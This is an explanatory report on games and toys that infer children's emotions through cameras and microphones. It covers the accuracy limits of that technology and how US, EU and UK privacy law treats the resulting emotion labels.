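# Consent, privacy and proportionality when games read children's emotions through cameras and microphones

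## What emotion monitoring in children's games is, and which rules apply

Emotion monitoring in children's games is the practice of recording a child's face or voice during play and using software to infer what the child feels. In *Fuzzy Approach for Audio-Video Emotion Recognition in Computer Games for Children*, Kozlov, Akram and Shamoi (2023) recorded a 7-year-old boy, their only participant, playing a fighting game, a racing game and a logic game. Their prototype software labelled the picture and sound moment by moment with emotions such as "happy", "sad" or "neutral". They also drew a mock-up of an app that would send parents a report on the child's main emotions in each game and how stable those emotions were. They hoped that designers would use the readings to improve games and that parents, with a psychologist's help, would use them to manage a child's gaming. They left trials in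 real settings for later.

### From recording to deletion

Data in such a system goes through five steps: recording, inference, storage, use and deletion. Kozlov and colleagues describe the recording and inference in detail but do not say how long they kept the boy's video or whether they deleted it.

A raw recording is the video or audio of the child before any analysis. Emotion recognition is software that infers a feeling from a person's face, voice or body. It produces an emotion label, such as "sad" or "happy 0.84", for one moment of play. The label is a guess rather than a measurement, since the camera records a smile and the software infers happiness from it. Some products also compute a facial template or a voiceprint, a numerical summary of a face or voice that software can use to recognise the same person again. A template can help a toy tell which child is playing. A product may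 use emotion labels or templates, either without the other.

Moxie, a talking robot for children aged 5 to 10, used both. Embodied's *Privacy policy* (2023) is unusually explicit about each step. The robot filmed the child, turned the video into "facial expression datapoints" and then deleted the video. This was on-device processing, meaning analysis on the child's own console, phone or toy, so the recording never goes to the company. The datapoints did go to the company's cloud storage, where the retention period (the time a company keeps data before deleting it) could be 18 months. Embodied used them to read the child's expression or analyse the child's emotion in order to "enhance the interaction". A promise to delete the video therefore does not necessarily cover the information that software has drawn from it.

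The remaining terms come from law and research ethics. Personal data is information relating to an identifiable person. US children's privacy law instead uses "personal information", which it defines by a list. Data minimisation is the rule that a company may collect only the data it needs for a stated purpose. Verifiable parental consent, a term of US law, is a parent's permission that the company has obtained by a method reasonably designed to show that it came from the parent. A child's own agreement is called assent, and a child's refusal is called dissent. A bystander is anyone in the recording other than the player. Proportionality is the test of whether an intrusion has a legitimate aim, achieves it, is the least intrusive way to achieve it, and brings enough benefit to justify the harm to the person.

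### Who wants the readings

Game designers want to know where a game delights, bores or upsets its players. Kozlov and colleagues expected automatic monitoring to let developers find a game's pivotal moments and fix problems in them. Designers can also use the emotion labels during play to build an adaptive game, which changes its difficulty, content or offers in response to data about the player.

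Emotion monitoring appeals to parents because it offers a view of their child's feelings, which can be hard to see. *Emotion AI for Language Learning Toys*, a case study by Hume AI, which sells software for measuring expression in speech, describes a stuffed animal that teaches Japanese children English. The toy asks about pancakes, a grandmother or a favourite memory, logs the child's mood and gives parents "emotional diaries". If it detects excitement about dinosaurs, it may suggest that the parents read dinosaur books with the child.

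Therapists might also want this record. Hume AI presents the diaries as a way to notice anxiety early, and Kozlov and colleagues imagined a psychologist reading their report alongside the parent. Neither reports a trial in which a clinician's use of the readings helped a child.

Toy makers hope to make toys that respond better and that children keep using. Bhushan (2026), in *AI Buddy Listens to Children and Responds With Real-Like Facial Expressions Instantly*, reports a claim by the Chinese education company Xueersi that children stay engaged with its emotion-mirroring toy three times longer than with traditional toys. Longer engagement is good for the maker, but the figure doesn't show whether it is good for the child.

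Advertisers are the most contested potential recipients of children's emotion data. For *Emotional artificial intelligence in children's toys and devices* (2021), McStay and Rosner interviewed 13 specialists from industry, academia, health and advocacy groups between 2019 and 2020. One of them, Ben Bland of the emotion-analytics company Sensum, predicted that data on negative emotion would sell for the most, because "people spend more when depressed". In their own documents, companies mostly deny using children's data this way. Embodied stated that Moxie shared no personal information with third parties for marketing. Miko, which makes a robot for children aged 5 to 10, promises in its *Privacy policy* (2026) not to use children's personal information for targeted advertising, though its clause on biometric data leaves room for advertising if a parent separately opts in. Another interviewee,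 Stephen Balkam of the Family Online Safety Institute, worried that universities, health-care providers and employers might one day see a childhood's worth of emotional tracking.

### How play differs from other monitored settings

A game can observe a child for as long as the child plays, day after day, while a clinic can observe only during an appointment. Kozlov and colleagues captured the boy's face every second. Miko's robot listens continually for the words "Hey, Miko" and keeps recording for ten seconds after the user stops talking.

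Most emotion monitoring in children's games happens at home, where children have had the least reason to expect an audience. Josh Golin, speaking for the Campaign for Commercial Free Childhood, told McStay and Rosner that he objected to a childhood in which "your own play in your own bedroom is no longer private". According to the *AI Toys Advisory* (2025) from the children's advocacy group Fairplay, children often confide in their favourite toys without fully understanding that the toys are recording or analysing them. Jag Minhas, who works for an emotional AI company, told McStay and Rosner that adults who dislike emotion recognition can switch it off or dispute its categories. McStay and Rosner judged that disputing the categories is impossible for young children.

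Pretend play makes emotion readings harder to interpret. Łukasz Kamieński, in The Hastings Center's *AI Toy Story*, describes how children with ordinary toys create both sides of a conversation. A child voicing a furious dragon may sound furious while having a lovely time. Many games are also designed to frighten or frustrate the player, so a run of "fear" labels during a fighting game could reflect distress or enjoyment.

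Other people are usually nearby when a child plays, and the device may record them too. Embodied warned that Moxie might record anyone within range of its camera and microphones, and Fairplay points to visiting children whose parents never consented. Miko acknowledges that its robot may capture the voices of people nearby and says the family "may need to notify" them and get any consent the law requires, which a young child is unlikely to do when a friend visits.

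### Products, claims and prototypes in 2025 and 2026

The Tamagotchi (1996) and the Furby (1998) simulated moods, and children were meant to keep them happy, but the toys could not read a child's mood. Cozmo, a small robot that Anki launched in 2016, used a camera to try to recognise anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise in the player's face. In 2021 McStay and Rosner still found such "emotoys" few and limited. In *The Machine-Readable Child* (2025), a study with funding from Canada's privacy commissioner, the same researchers reported growing use of the technology in education, toys, gaming and AI companions.

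Sales of AI companion toys have risen from $2.31 billion in 2023 to $3.1 billion, according to Kamieński's essay for The Hastings Center. Nearly half of the parents in Common Sense Media's *AI in the Toy Box* (2026) had bought or considered one. These figures cover talking toys in general, and even a toy that chats about feelings may not contain emotion recognition. In a University of Cambridge study, Gabbo, a cuddly toy with a chatbot inside, gave awkward replies when children aged three to five expressed affection or sadness, as The Daily Ittefaq's *AI toys for children can misread emotions* (2026) reports.

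Moxie, a robot made by Embodied, is the clearest documented case of emotion analysis in a toy that families could buy. If parents withdrew consent to the data collection, the robot was disabled. Embodied announced in December 2024 that it was closing for lack of money, and Popular Science's *‘I love you… goodbye’* explains that Moxie could not hold a conversation without the company's cloud service.

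Miko is harder to classify because its policy reserves the right to collect data on emotions but leaves open whether its robots do so. Under the policy of 30 March 2026, which covers the Miko 3 and Miko Mini robots, the company may collect users' "face, voice and emotional states" and may keep biometric data for up to three years after the last use. An undated listing by the retailer Fynd advertises a Miko 3 that "identifies, recollects, and remembers the child's moods". Neither document explains how the robot identifies a mood. In a letter of 11 February 2026 from the Office of Senator Blackburn (2026), the US senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal asked the company what data "emotional states" referred to. The phrase was still in the policy seven weeks later, and the company's retention schedule lists voice, photos, transcripts and gameplay but not emotions.

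Miko's public assurances are hard to reconcile with that policy. On *Safety, Privacy & Responsible AI*, a page for parents, Miko promises "No facial recognition data stored", but its policy describes storing and recognising a child's unique face and voice data. Where the data is held may partly explain the difference. Ritvik Sharma, a senior vice president at the company, said in OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025) that facial recognition is optional and that the robot processes all visual data itself. Yet under the policy, parents may also delete biometric data "from our systems". Policies and public assurances are in any case weak evidence of what a company does. According to the letter from the Office of Senator Blackburn, staff of the two senators captured a Miko 3's network traffic and found thousands of the toy's spoken replies to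 children open to public download.

Other claims rest on marketing alone. KEYi advertises Loona, a robot pet for families with children, as having "95% accuracy in recognizing facial expressions and gestures", but does not describe the test behind the figure. Even if the figure were sound, it would measure recognition of expressions and gestures, not feelings. On KEYi's own site, Zhang (2026) credits the robot with "emotional AI" in *What Is Loona Petbot?*. Xueersi's AI Buddy, for ages 6 to 12, supposedly detects excitement, frustration or anger in the voice, but it had no price or release date when Bhushan wrote about it in January 2026. Hume AI does not name the Japanese company behind its stuffed animal or show that the toy ever went on sale. In video games, the system of Kozlov and colleagues is a prototype, and its parent report is a mock-up.

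Giella (2026), in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*, reports that Amazon removed children's chatbot toys from Miko, Curio, Ropet and other brands, by Fairplay's count, and now requires makers to get approval in advance. Testers at the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund had found faults including a toy that took photographs even when the setting to prevent this was on. Amazon will also stop selling such toys in California when the state's ban begins, according to KQED's *Amazon Unlists Most AI Chatbot Toys Over Child Safety Concerns* (2026). California's four-year moratorium starts on 1 January 2027 and covers toys for children under 16. New York's five-year moratorium starts on 22 February 2027 and covers toys for children aged 12 and younger. Both target chatbots, so they may not cover a robot that reads faces but does not converse.

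### The rules and the ages they cover

In the United States, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) of 1998 gives parents control over the personal information that online services collect from children under 13. Miko and Embodied both name it in their policies. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects the personal data of people of every age. When an online service relies on consent, a parent must consent for any child below an age that each member state sets between 13 and 16. The UK data protection regulator's Children's Code contains design standards for online services that people under 18 are likely to use.

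The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems, including emotion recognition, according to their use and risk, and has no general age limit. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child covers everyone under 18, unless national law sets an earlier age of majority, and binds governments rather than companies. It protects privacy and play. The Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *Responsible AI and Children* points out that a later UN document, General Comment 25, explains how the Convention applies in the digital environment, which includes AI.

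The different age limits produce odd results for teenagers. A 14-year-old is too old for COPPA, can consent alone to an online game's use of data in the United Kingdom, where the minimum age is 13, and needs a parent's consent in Germany, where it is 16. The same teenager still counts as a child under the UK code and the Convention. The rules also vary by country. Of these five sets of rules, only the Convention is in force in Kazakhstan, where Kozlov and colleagues work. The United States is the only UN member state that has not ratified it. Rosner and McStay found that Canada's general privacy law for businesses has no specific protection for children's data, biometric data or data about emotions.

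## How a camera and microphone produce an emotion label, and how often it is wrong

Kozlov and colleagues built their prototype largely from free software that any developer can download. They describe almost every stage of it, so a reader can see how the system turns a picture of a boy at a computer into the label "happy", and where errors enter.

### From a screenshot to seven scores

Once a second, a script takes a screenshot of the game and the child's face. A face detector then finds the face in the image. The developer can use either a neural network or an older method that searches for characteristic patterns of light and dark. Neither identifies whose face it is, so if a sister leans into view, the next label could be based on her face.

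An emotion network then gives the face seven scores between 0 and 1, for angry, disgust, fear, happy, sad, surprise and neutral. In one frame of the fighting game, the boy scored 0.84 for happy and 0.14 for neutral. The seven scores add up to 1, so the network still scores a puzzled, bored or concentrating child as some mixture of the seven.

Kozlov and colleagues trained the network on FER 2013, a public collection of 35,887 greyscale images of faces, each 48 pixels square and with one of the seven labels. They report 78% accuracy on test data. This is how often the network's label matched the one somebody had given the photograph, and nobody can now ask the people photographed what they felt. The collection includes some children, but the training mixed all ages. They list the difference between adults' and children's faces as a limitation and plan to retrain their models on children only.

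A separate speech model labels each second of sound from the tone and pitch of the voice. It learned from four collections, totalling 12,162 clips, of adult actors speaking English sentences in a prescribed emotion. Its accuracy on test data was 60.74%. Actors try to make the emotion easy to hear, which a seven-year-old muttering during a racing game has no reason to do.

### Merging the face and the voice

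For each emotion, the prototype combines the audio and video intensities using fuzzy logic, a method in which a number can belong partly to several categories. An intensity of 30%, for instance, might count as somewhat "low" and somewhat "medium". The system applies nine rules, such as "if the audio is low and the video is high, the overall intensity is high". Each rule counts to the degree that its conditions hold. The software overlays the results and takes the centre of the combined shape as the overall intensity.

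Kozlov and colleagues work through a hypothetical example in which happiness is 12% in the audio and 85% in the video, and the merged score is 47.55%. The rule quoted above fits these inputs best. Its output, "High", is the middle of five output levels, which helps to explain why strong happiness in the face gives a merged score just below one half. A plain average would have been 48.5%. The two decimal places come from the arithmetic and add no knowledge about the child. The paper contains no merged score for any of the boy's three games.

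The printed rules contain an error, because rules 5 and 8 have the same inputs, medium audio and medium video, but rule 5 gives "High" and rule 8 gives "Very High". No rule covers high audio with medium video, so rule 8 is probably a misprint for that case. If the software uses the rules as printed, it has two outputs for the first combination and none for the second. The rules also give the camera more weight than the microphone. A strong signal in the face with a weak one in the voice produces "High", while the reverse produces only "Sometimes". Kozlov and colleagues do not describe any test of these choices against children's behaviour.

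### One boy, two readings

The fighting game shows how much the speech and face models can disagree. The speech model produced nine labels from about ten seconds of sound: four "sad", three "disgust", one "happy" and one "fearful". The face model scored 262 frames, averaging 0.59 for neutral, 0.18 for happy, 0.11 for sad and 0.0 for disgust. The speech labels suggest that the boy was mostly sad or disgusted, while the face scores suggest that he was mostly calm and sometimes happy.

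The comparison is loose because the sound covers a much shorter period than the images. Still, the face network scored disgust at zero in all five frames that the paper prints, while a third of the speech model's labels were disgust. The cause could be the boy's voice, the actors' recordings or noise from the game. Kozlov and colleagues do not explain how they separated the boy's voice from other sounds, and they leave for future work the question of how sound and video emotions "connect and contrast".

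The paper does not show which reading was closer to what the boy felt. It does not report that anyone asked him, and the researchers had no observer's notes to compare with the labels. They hope to interview participants in later trials. Because the experiment involved only one child, it also cannot show whether the same disagreement would appear in others.

Errors of this kind could also distort the report that the prototype would send to parents. Kozlov and colleagues link a child's "emotional stability" to the standard deviation of the scores, a measure of how much they vary. In the fighting game, the happy score went from 0.01 to 0.84 between two of the printed frames. Scores vary when the child's mood changes, but also when he turns his head and the network gets the next frame wrong, and a parent would see "instability" in either case.

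### What the percentages mean over an hour

Two illustrations show what these accuracies could mean in use. They are arithmetic with assumed numbers, not findings.

If the software labelled every second of an hour's play and made errors at the same rate as on its test data, about 790 of the 3,600 face labels (22%) and 1,410 of the 3,600 speech labels (39.26%) would be wrong. The error rates might well be higher in a real hour of play, because the test data resembled the training data more closely than recordings of a child at home do. The child may also say nothing for long stretches.

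Suppose a developer wants an alert whenever a child is frustrated. The child is frustrated for 5% of the hour, or 180 seconds. The detector judges each second and is right 78% of the time, whether or not the child is frustrated. It correctly flags about 140 of the frustrated seconds and misses the other 40. It is wrong for 22% of the remaining 3,420 seconds, which adds about 752 false alerts. Only about 16% of its 892 alerts are correct.

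False alerts outnumber true ones because the child spends far more time not frustrated, and even a modest error rate over that time produces many false alerts. If the game were so hard that the child was frustrated 30% of the time, about 60% of the alerts would be true. When the child is frustrated 5% of the time, the detector would need to be right 95% of the time for even half of its alerts to be true. Overall accuracy can hide this problem, because a detector that never raised an alert would be right for 95% of this hour but miss all of the frustration.

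False alerts matter less to a designer who averages many sessions than to a child whose game reacts to every alert. But averaging helps only when the errors are random enough to cancel out. If the software makes the same mistake every time a child's face takes a certain shape, averaging more sessions won't remove the error.

### Tests on children's faces

*Whose Face Is It Anyway?* (Hallmen, Kampa and André, 2026) found this kind of repeated mistake in five widely used models when it tested them on children. All five had learned expressions from AffectNet, a large collection of mostly adult faces. The models were right 46% of the time when a child's mouth was open and 69% of the time when it was closed. About two thirds of the open-mouth errors were the label "surprise", and the more the child's jaw dropped, the more of the models gave that answer. Children shout, laugh, talk and gape at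 the screen as they play, so a game would often make this error.

All five models also tended to label fear as surprise. On average, they labeled 56% of the photographs of frightened children as surprise and only 38% as fear. People may also confuse the two. Kozlov and colleagues cite research suggesting that fear and surprise look alike in their early phases because both raise the eyebrows.

Accuracy depended heavily on how the researchers who made each collection had recorded the children:

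| Test material | Accuracy of the five models |
|---|---|
| Posed studio portraits, facing the camera (80 images) | 66% to 96% |
| Posed or prompted expressions (158 images) | 53% to 76% |
| Portraits of 10- to 17-year-olds, some looking away (533 images) | 48% to 69% |
| Varied portraits of 2- to 8-year-olds, mouths open or closed (1,192 images) | 49% to 64% |
| Video clips of spontaneous reactions | 30% to 42% |

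Spontaneous video is the closest of these to footage of a child playing a game. The best model scored about eight percentage points above the 34% that labelling every clip "happy" would have scored. On another set of spontaneous clips, the models were again only slightly better than chance, and happiness was the only state they detected appreciably above chance. Hallmen and colleagues point out that these models classify single frames and that speech moves a child's face more than the emotion does. They recommend models that track the face over time.

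It is harder to say how much of the error comes from the children's age. On a standard set of adult photographs from everyday settings, the same five models scored between 44% and 68%, about the same as on the varied portraits of young children. They also judged how pleasant a feeling was about as poorly on unfamiliar videos of adults as on videos of children. Hallmen and colleagues therefore do not present their audit as measuring the effect of age alone. Other evidence suggests a specific problem with children. *Bridging the gap in FER* (Gaya-Morey, Sanchez-Perez and colleagues, 2025) describes an evaluation in which FaceReader, a commercial expression-reading program, agreed strongly with human judges on computer-generated faces of most age groups, but not of children.

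Training on children's faces helps, which is the best evidence that training on adults is part of the problem. *Improved Digital Therapy for Developmental Pediatrics Using Domain-Specific Artificial Intelligence* (Washington, 2022) collected children's faces through GuessWhat, a phone game that the Stanford team designed largely for children with autism and other developmental conditions. A parent holds the phone to their forehead, and the camera films the child acting out the emotion shown on the screen. The game yielded 2,155 videos from 456 children, and nine annotators helped to produce 39,968 labelled frames from them.

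Washington then tested networks on the Child Affective Facial Expression set (CAFE), which also supplied the portraits of 2- to 8-year-olds in the table. A network trained only on public collections of faces reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each emotion) of 52.5%. Adding the GuessWhat frames to the training data raised that to 66.9%. Untrained adults who labelled the CAFE pictures were right about 66% of the time on average.

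Hallmen and colleagues found a remedy that needs less computing. They retrained only each network's last layer, which turns the network's description of a face into an emotion label. When they added labelled pictures of children to the training data, accuracy on children the models had not seen rose by 21 to 27 percentage points on CAFE, with a negligible loss on adults. Pictures of only 10 to 25 children produced most of the gain. But the improvement did not reliably carry over to other collections of pictures. A game company would therefore need labelled pictures of children like its own players, in the conditions in which they play, and would have to record some children to improve accuracy on others.

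Even good scores on these collections are limited evidence, because the children mostly acted their emotions. Washington notes that ethics committees do not let researchers provoke real fear or sadness in children, and calls the acted versions "fake emotion evocations". The GuessWhat frames include 13,332 happy faces but only 947 sad and 643 angry ones. The labels are also least certain for the emotions parents and designers might most want to detect. At least 90% of adult judges agreed with the official label on 233 of the CAFE pictures. Of those, 131 were happy and 58 neutral, and none showed fear. Washington's network labelled 90.1% of these pictures correctly and did worse on pictures where people disagreed more.

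### Race, gaze and autism

Hallmen and colleagues found no sign that darker skin made the models less accurate, though they compared race labels and did not measure skin tone. The models were right on 60% of pictures of Black children and 61% of pictures of White children. Accuracy was lower for South Asian children, at 53%, but the set included only ten of them, and Hallmen and colleagues treat this finding as exploratory. They suspect that the adult training pictures contain too few South Asian faces. Accuracy did not clearly differ by gender or between most ages. The models scored about six points lower on children who looked away from the camera than on those who faced it, which could matter when a child is watching the game.

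Accuracy matters especially for children with autism, because developers often propose emotion recognition as an aid for them. In 2020 Kalantarian, Jedoui and colleagues tested several commercial classifiers on frames from GuessWhat sessions with children whose parents had reported autism. None of the classifiers labelled more than about 60% of the 2,602 frames correctly, and none recognised more than 11% of the 51 angry ones. Because all the children had autism, the study cannot show how much of the error came from autism and how much from their being children. There is reason to expect that autism has some effect, since research cited in *Video and Text-Based Affect Analysis of Children in Play Therapy* (Doyran, Türkmen and colleagues, 2019) found less complex movement around the eyes in autistic children.

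### Real play in a therapy room

Doyran and colleagues studied unstaged play in 151 play-therapy sessions with 54 children aged 4 to 10, most of whom had emotional or behavioural problems. Two fixed cameras filmed each session from the corners of the room, and clinicians rated how much anger, anxiety, pleasure and sadness the child showed in play. The child's face was visible to the software only about 5% of the time. A player sitting in front of a webcam would be easier to film, but a robot on the floor with a child might often film only the back of the child's head.

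The software's readings of the face correlated weakly to moderately with the clinicians' ratings. For pleasure, the correlation was 0.33 (0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one), which accounts for about 11% of the variation in the ratings. For anxiety, the correlation was 0.10 for the face and 0.35 for a score based on the child's words. Word-based scores also matched the ratings better for sadness and anger. Doyran and colleagues describe children's expressions as highly idiosyncratic and doubt that better expression analysis would help much. They still thought the software could help therapists find particular moments in hours of recordings to review and judge for themselves.

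### Children's voices and words

Doyran and colleagues did not analyse tone of voice because their sound recordings were not good enough. The children's speech was also difficult to transcribe because they mispronounced words or mumbled, and became harder to understand when they were angry. The therapists often repeated or rephrased what the child had said, so adding their words improved the software's estimate of the child's anger, but a toy alone with a child would not have a therapist's words to analyse.

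Researchers have fewer recordings of children's emotional speech than of adults'. One important collection, the FAU Aibo corpus, holds 8.9 hours of German children talking to a robot dog. In a 2009 contest that used it, the best single entry in the five-category task correctly labelled about 42% of the speech, averaged across the categories, compared with 20% for guessing. Newer models would probably do better, but the speech of children talking freely to a toy was much harder to classify than that of actors reading sentences.

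Doyran and colleagues note that emotion detection does not work very well across languages and that developers should normally train and test a system in the same one. This matters for Hume AI's toy that logs the moods of Japanese children learning English, because a hesitant voice could come from sadness or from the effort of finding a foreign word.

Many toys respond to feelings through words alone, and they can fail by mishearing a child before any analysis of emotion begins. The University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* describes a study in which researchers filmed 14 children at London children's centres playing with Curio's chatbot toy Gabbo, then interviewed each child and a parent. When a three-year-old said "I'm sad", the toy misheard and answered, "Don't worry! I'm a happy little bot", then suggested that they keep the fun going.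 The researchers thought this might have signalled that the child's sadness was unimportant. When a five-year-old said "I love you", the toy replied with a reminder to "ensure interactions adhere to the guidelines provided".

In the first case the toy got the words wrong. In the second the child's meaning was plain, but the toy still gave an absurd reply. Better emotion recognition might have helped with the sad child, but not with the affectionate one. Gabbo also sometimes mistook a parent's voice for the child's. In a product that logs a child's moods, the same mistake would record the parent's feelings as the child's.

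Pretend play also caused problems. When a three-year-old offered Gabbo an imaginary present, the toy replied that it couldn't open the present and changed the subject. Spichak reports in *Policymakers and Researchers Zero In On the Impact of AI Toys* that when a child told the toy it was time to sleep, it answered that it did not sleep. *A super-duper awesome pet*, a preprint on three- to five-year-olds' play with a generative AI toy, also found that the toy handled pretence and play involving other people poorly, and that the children were curious about what it could perceive. A toy that cannot follow pretend play is unlikely to be good at telling a pretend sulk from a real one.

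The Cambridge researchers kept their study small so that they could observe play closely, and it gives no error rate for Gabbo or for AI toys in general. According to Spichak, the team found only seven earlier studies, all published between 2019 and 2022, before toys with large language models became common. Curio responded that improving the toy's interactions and maintaining parental controls were priorities, according to Digital Watch's *Cambridge researchers warn AI toys misread children's emotions*.

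### Whether a face reveals a feeling

The tests on faces mostly compare the software's labels with labels people gave to the same expressions. A model could match those labels perfectly and still be wrong about the child if the expression is a poor guide to the feeling. Psychologists have argued for decades about how well expressions indicate feelings. The seven labels in the Kozlov prototype come from the theory, associated with the psychologist Paul Ekman, that each of a few basic emotions has its own facial expression across cultures.

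*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a 2019 review by Barrett, Adolphs, Marsella and colleagues, found that adults in the studies it covered scowled on only about 30% of the occasions when they were angry. That is more often than chance would predict, but most anger came without a scowl. People also scowl for other reasons, as a child might when concentrating on a puzzle. Barrett and colleagues concluded that software could detect a scowl but could not safely infer anger from it, and that the same problem affected other emotions.

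Cowen, Sauter, Tracy and Keltner replied in the same journal that year, in *Mapping the Passions*. They argued that the weakness lay in the short list of emotions. They said faces, voices and bodies convey dozens of varieties of feeling, often in blends, so testing six stock expressions cannot show whether expressions carry information. In 2021 Cowen, Keltner and colleagues applied machine learning to six million videos from 144 countries and found that 16 kinds of facial expression tended to occur in similar situations across the world.

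That study is strong evidence that expressions are not arbitrary. It is weaker evidence about what people feel, because the videos included no record of their subjects' feelings and the software learned its categories from human raters. Cowen also has a commercial interest in the question, as the founder of Hume AI. Even if he and his colleagues are right, their argument counts against the Kozlov prototype, which uses the short list they reject.

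Later work that compared expressions directly with emotions has mostly supported the sceptics. Durán and Fernández-Dols pooled the results of many studies in a 2021 meta-analysis and found that the full predicted expression accompanied the emotion only about 13% of the time. Including partial expressions raised the figure to about 23%. Defenders of expression reading can answer that real faces are subtler than the predicted patterns and that a good model might learn the subtler signs, but showing this would require data on what people felt, which most training collections lack.

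Evidence from children about the same age as Kozlov's participant points the same way, except for joy. For a study published in 2018, Castro, Camras, Halberstadt and a colleague filmed 120 children aged seven to nine discussing emotional events with their mothers. The children showed joyful expressions more often in joyful episodes than in others, but showed expressions of anger, fear and sadness more often in episodes that did not match those feelings. Observers' judgments of all four emotions still matched the children's own reports, so people could often recognise the feelings even though the standard expressions, apart from joy, were a poor guide to them. Happiness was also the only state that the models tested by Hallmen and colleagues could identify appreciably better than chance in spontaneous clips.

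## Whether emotional readings count as protected data

The law can protect an emotion label even if the label is wrong. Protection depends mainly on what kind of data the label is, and laws classify data differently. US law protects a list of identifiers and the information a company attaches to them. The GDPR protects any information about an identifiable person. The EU's AI Act regulates the software that produces the label, even if that software never identifies the child.

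### The US list

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which writes and enforces COPPA's detailed rules, defines what counts as personal information. The definition includes names, addresses, phone numbers, persistent identifiers such as a device's serial number, and any photo, video or audio file that contains a child's image or voice. A game that uploads webcam footage of a seven-year-old is therefore collecting personal information, even if no software analyses the footage.

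The Federal Trade Commission's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) added biometric identifiers to its list of personal information, and companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply. The rule covers any biometric identifier that "can be used" to recognise a person automatically or semi-automatically, such as a fingerprint, voiceprint, facial template or gait pattern. A facial template therefore counts even if the company that made it never uses it to recognise anyone.

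Several industry groups wanted the entry to cover only an identifier that "is used" for recognition, which they thought was less vague and fitted the statute better. Other commenters asked for an exception when a service uses biometric identifiers without identifying the user, which would have suited a game that analyses faces only for mood. The FTC rejected both proposals. It reasoned that COPPA covers "individually identifiable" information, and that a Social Security number is on the list however a company uses it. It also thought a test of actual use would be harder to enforce and could encourage companies to stockpile sensitive data for later. Finally, it considered how permanent biometric identifiers are, because a child can change an email address but not a face.

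Some companies also asked the FTC to exempt biometric data that they delete promptly. Opponents answered that deletion would be hard to verify and that even brief storage exposes the data to theft. The FTC sided with the opponents, though a separate exception covers some voice recordings.

The words "can be used" could bring some intermediate steps of emotion recognition within the rule. Before a network produces a result such as "happy 0.84", it turns the picture into a long series of numbers that describe the face. Those numbers are a biometric identifier, whatever the company calls them, if they are detailed enough for software to recognise the same child again, but not if they record only that the corners of the mouth rose. A company that uploads something like Moxie's "facial expression datapoints" would need to know which kind it has.

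### The phrase the FTC dropped

The FTC's January 2024 proposal looked broader. Its examples of biometric identifiers ended with "data derived from voice data, gait data, or facial data", and an emotion label is data derived from a face or voice. The FTC removed the phrase from the final rule.

Many commenters called the FTC's proposal vague or too broad. Some argued that the data it covered often cannot be used to identify or contact a particular child, so COPPA gave the FTC no power to regulate it. They also warned about the proposal's effect on virtual reality, educational technology, connected toys and speech apps for children with disabilities. Others saw a conflict with the FTC's plan to let services collect certain voice recordings without a parent's prior consent.

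Some consumer groups wanted a broader rule that covered any information derived from biometric data. A coalition of state attorneys general suggested including recordings from which software could extract a template, and data generated from those recordings. Children's advocates feared uses such as neuromarketing, targeted advertising and "engagement maximization". These uses are the best argument for a broader rule because none of them requires a template. With only emotion labels and an account number, a company could learn that a child buys more when sad.

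The FTC accepted that the phrase might include data that cannot currently be used to identify and contact anyone. It said it had meant to cover templates, so it named facial templates and voiceprints in the final rule instead. The label "sad" is not a biometric identifier under that rule, because it applies to millions of children and cannot distinguish one from another.

Keeping the phrase might not have changed this, because it stood in a list of examples of identifiers that can be used for recognition, and a one-word label cannot be used to recognise anyone. But the phrase would have given the FTC or a state an argument for covering labels as biometric identifiers, and the FTC's explanation for removing it now counts against that argument.

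### Labels as information about the child

The last item on the US list is a better basis for treating emotional readings as protected data. It covers "information concerning the child or the parents of that child" if the company collects it online from the child and combines it with another item on the list.

Commenters disagreed about whether information "concerning the child" includes inferences. A consumer group asked the FTC to state that it does, pointing out that companies use inferences to sort people for marketing and arguing that parents should be able to find out about them and delete them. Industry groups asked the FTC to confirm the opposite. The FTC did neither and kept the existing wording, which it described as broad. It excluded only inferences from information that came from sources other than a child, concluding that it could not cover these because COPPA regulates collection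 from children.

Suppose a game films an eight-year-old losing a level, infers that she is frustrated and saves "frustrated 0.71" to her account. If the account also holds an email address or a device identifier, the label is probably personal information, because it concerns the child and the company has combined it with an item the rule lists. The FTC did not discuss emotion labels when it settled the wording, but its 2024 proposal had noted that inferred data could fall under the rule when combined with listed information. The company's best defence would be that it collected a video and created the label itself. However, the FTC excluded inferences because their source was someone or something other than the child, and here the source is the child's own face.

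An emotion label stored only with a username may fall outside COPPA if other players cannot use that username to contact the child. The FTC considered listing such usernames as personal information and decided against it. However, an online game will usually also have an internet address or a device identifier for the player.

On-device processing complicates the test. In the debate over avatars, some commenters argued that a photo that never leaves the device is outside COPPA because the company has not collected it online. The FTC reported this argument but did not rule on it when it decided how to treat avatars. If the argument is right, a company can analyse video on a child's tablet without collecting the video. But if the tablet then sends the emotion label to the company with a device identifier, the company collects the label online from the child and can no longer claim that it merely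 created the label on its own servers.

The treatment of avatars matters for games in which a character copies the player's expressions. The FTC had asked whether an avatar generated from a child's image should count as personal information even if the child uploads no photo. The attorneys general thought that someone might reconstruct biometric data from an avatar, and another commenter feared that companies would use avatars "to analyze and influence a child's behavior". Most commenters opposed the idea, and several argued that avatars protect privacy by standing in for the real child. The FTC left avatars off the list because it had too little evidence that they identify individuals and thought companies would struggle to tell whether an avatar was based on a real child's picture. An avatar that a company collects from a child and combines with a listed identifier is still personal information,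 and by the same logic so is a log of the avatar's smiles collected and combined in that way.

### Personal data in the EU and the UK

The GDPR and the UK's version of it don't limit personal data to a fixed list, so an emotion label on a child's account is personal data even though it is a guess. The label is a program's assessment of the child, and the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in 2017 that personal data includes opinions and assessments. The case concerned Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland who had asked to see his exam script, and the court held that the examiner's comments were his personal data.

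Removing the account number does not necessarily make an emotion label anonymous. Under the GDPR, the label is still personal data if anyone is reasonably likely to identify the person from it, alone or with other information. If a studio can match the time on each label with its login records, it still holds personal data.

Whether emotional readings are personal data can also depend on who holds them. In September 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on comments that an EU banking agency had sent to a consultancy under code numbers instead of names. It held that coded data can be personal for the organisation that has the key but not for a recipient with no realistic means of identifying anyone. A studio that sends coded emotion labels to an analytics firm would therefore still be handling personal data, while the firm might not be.

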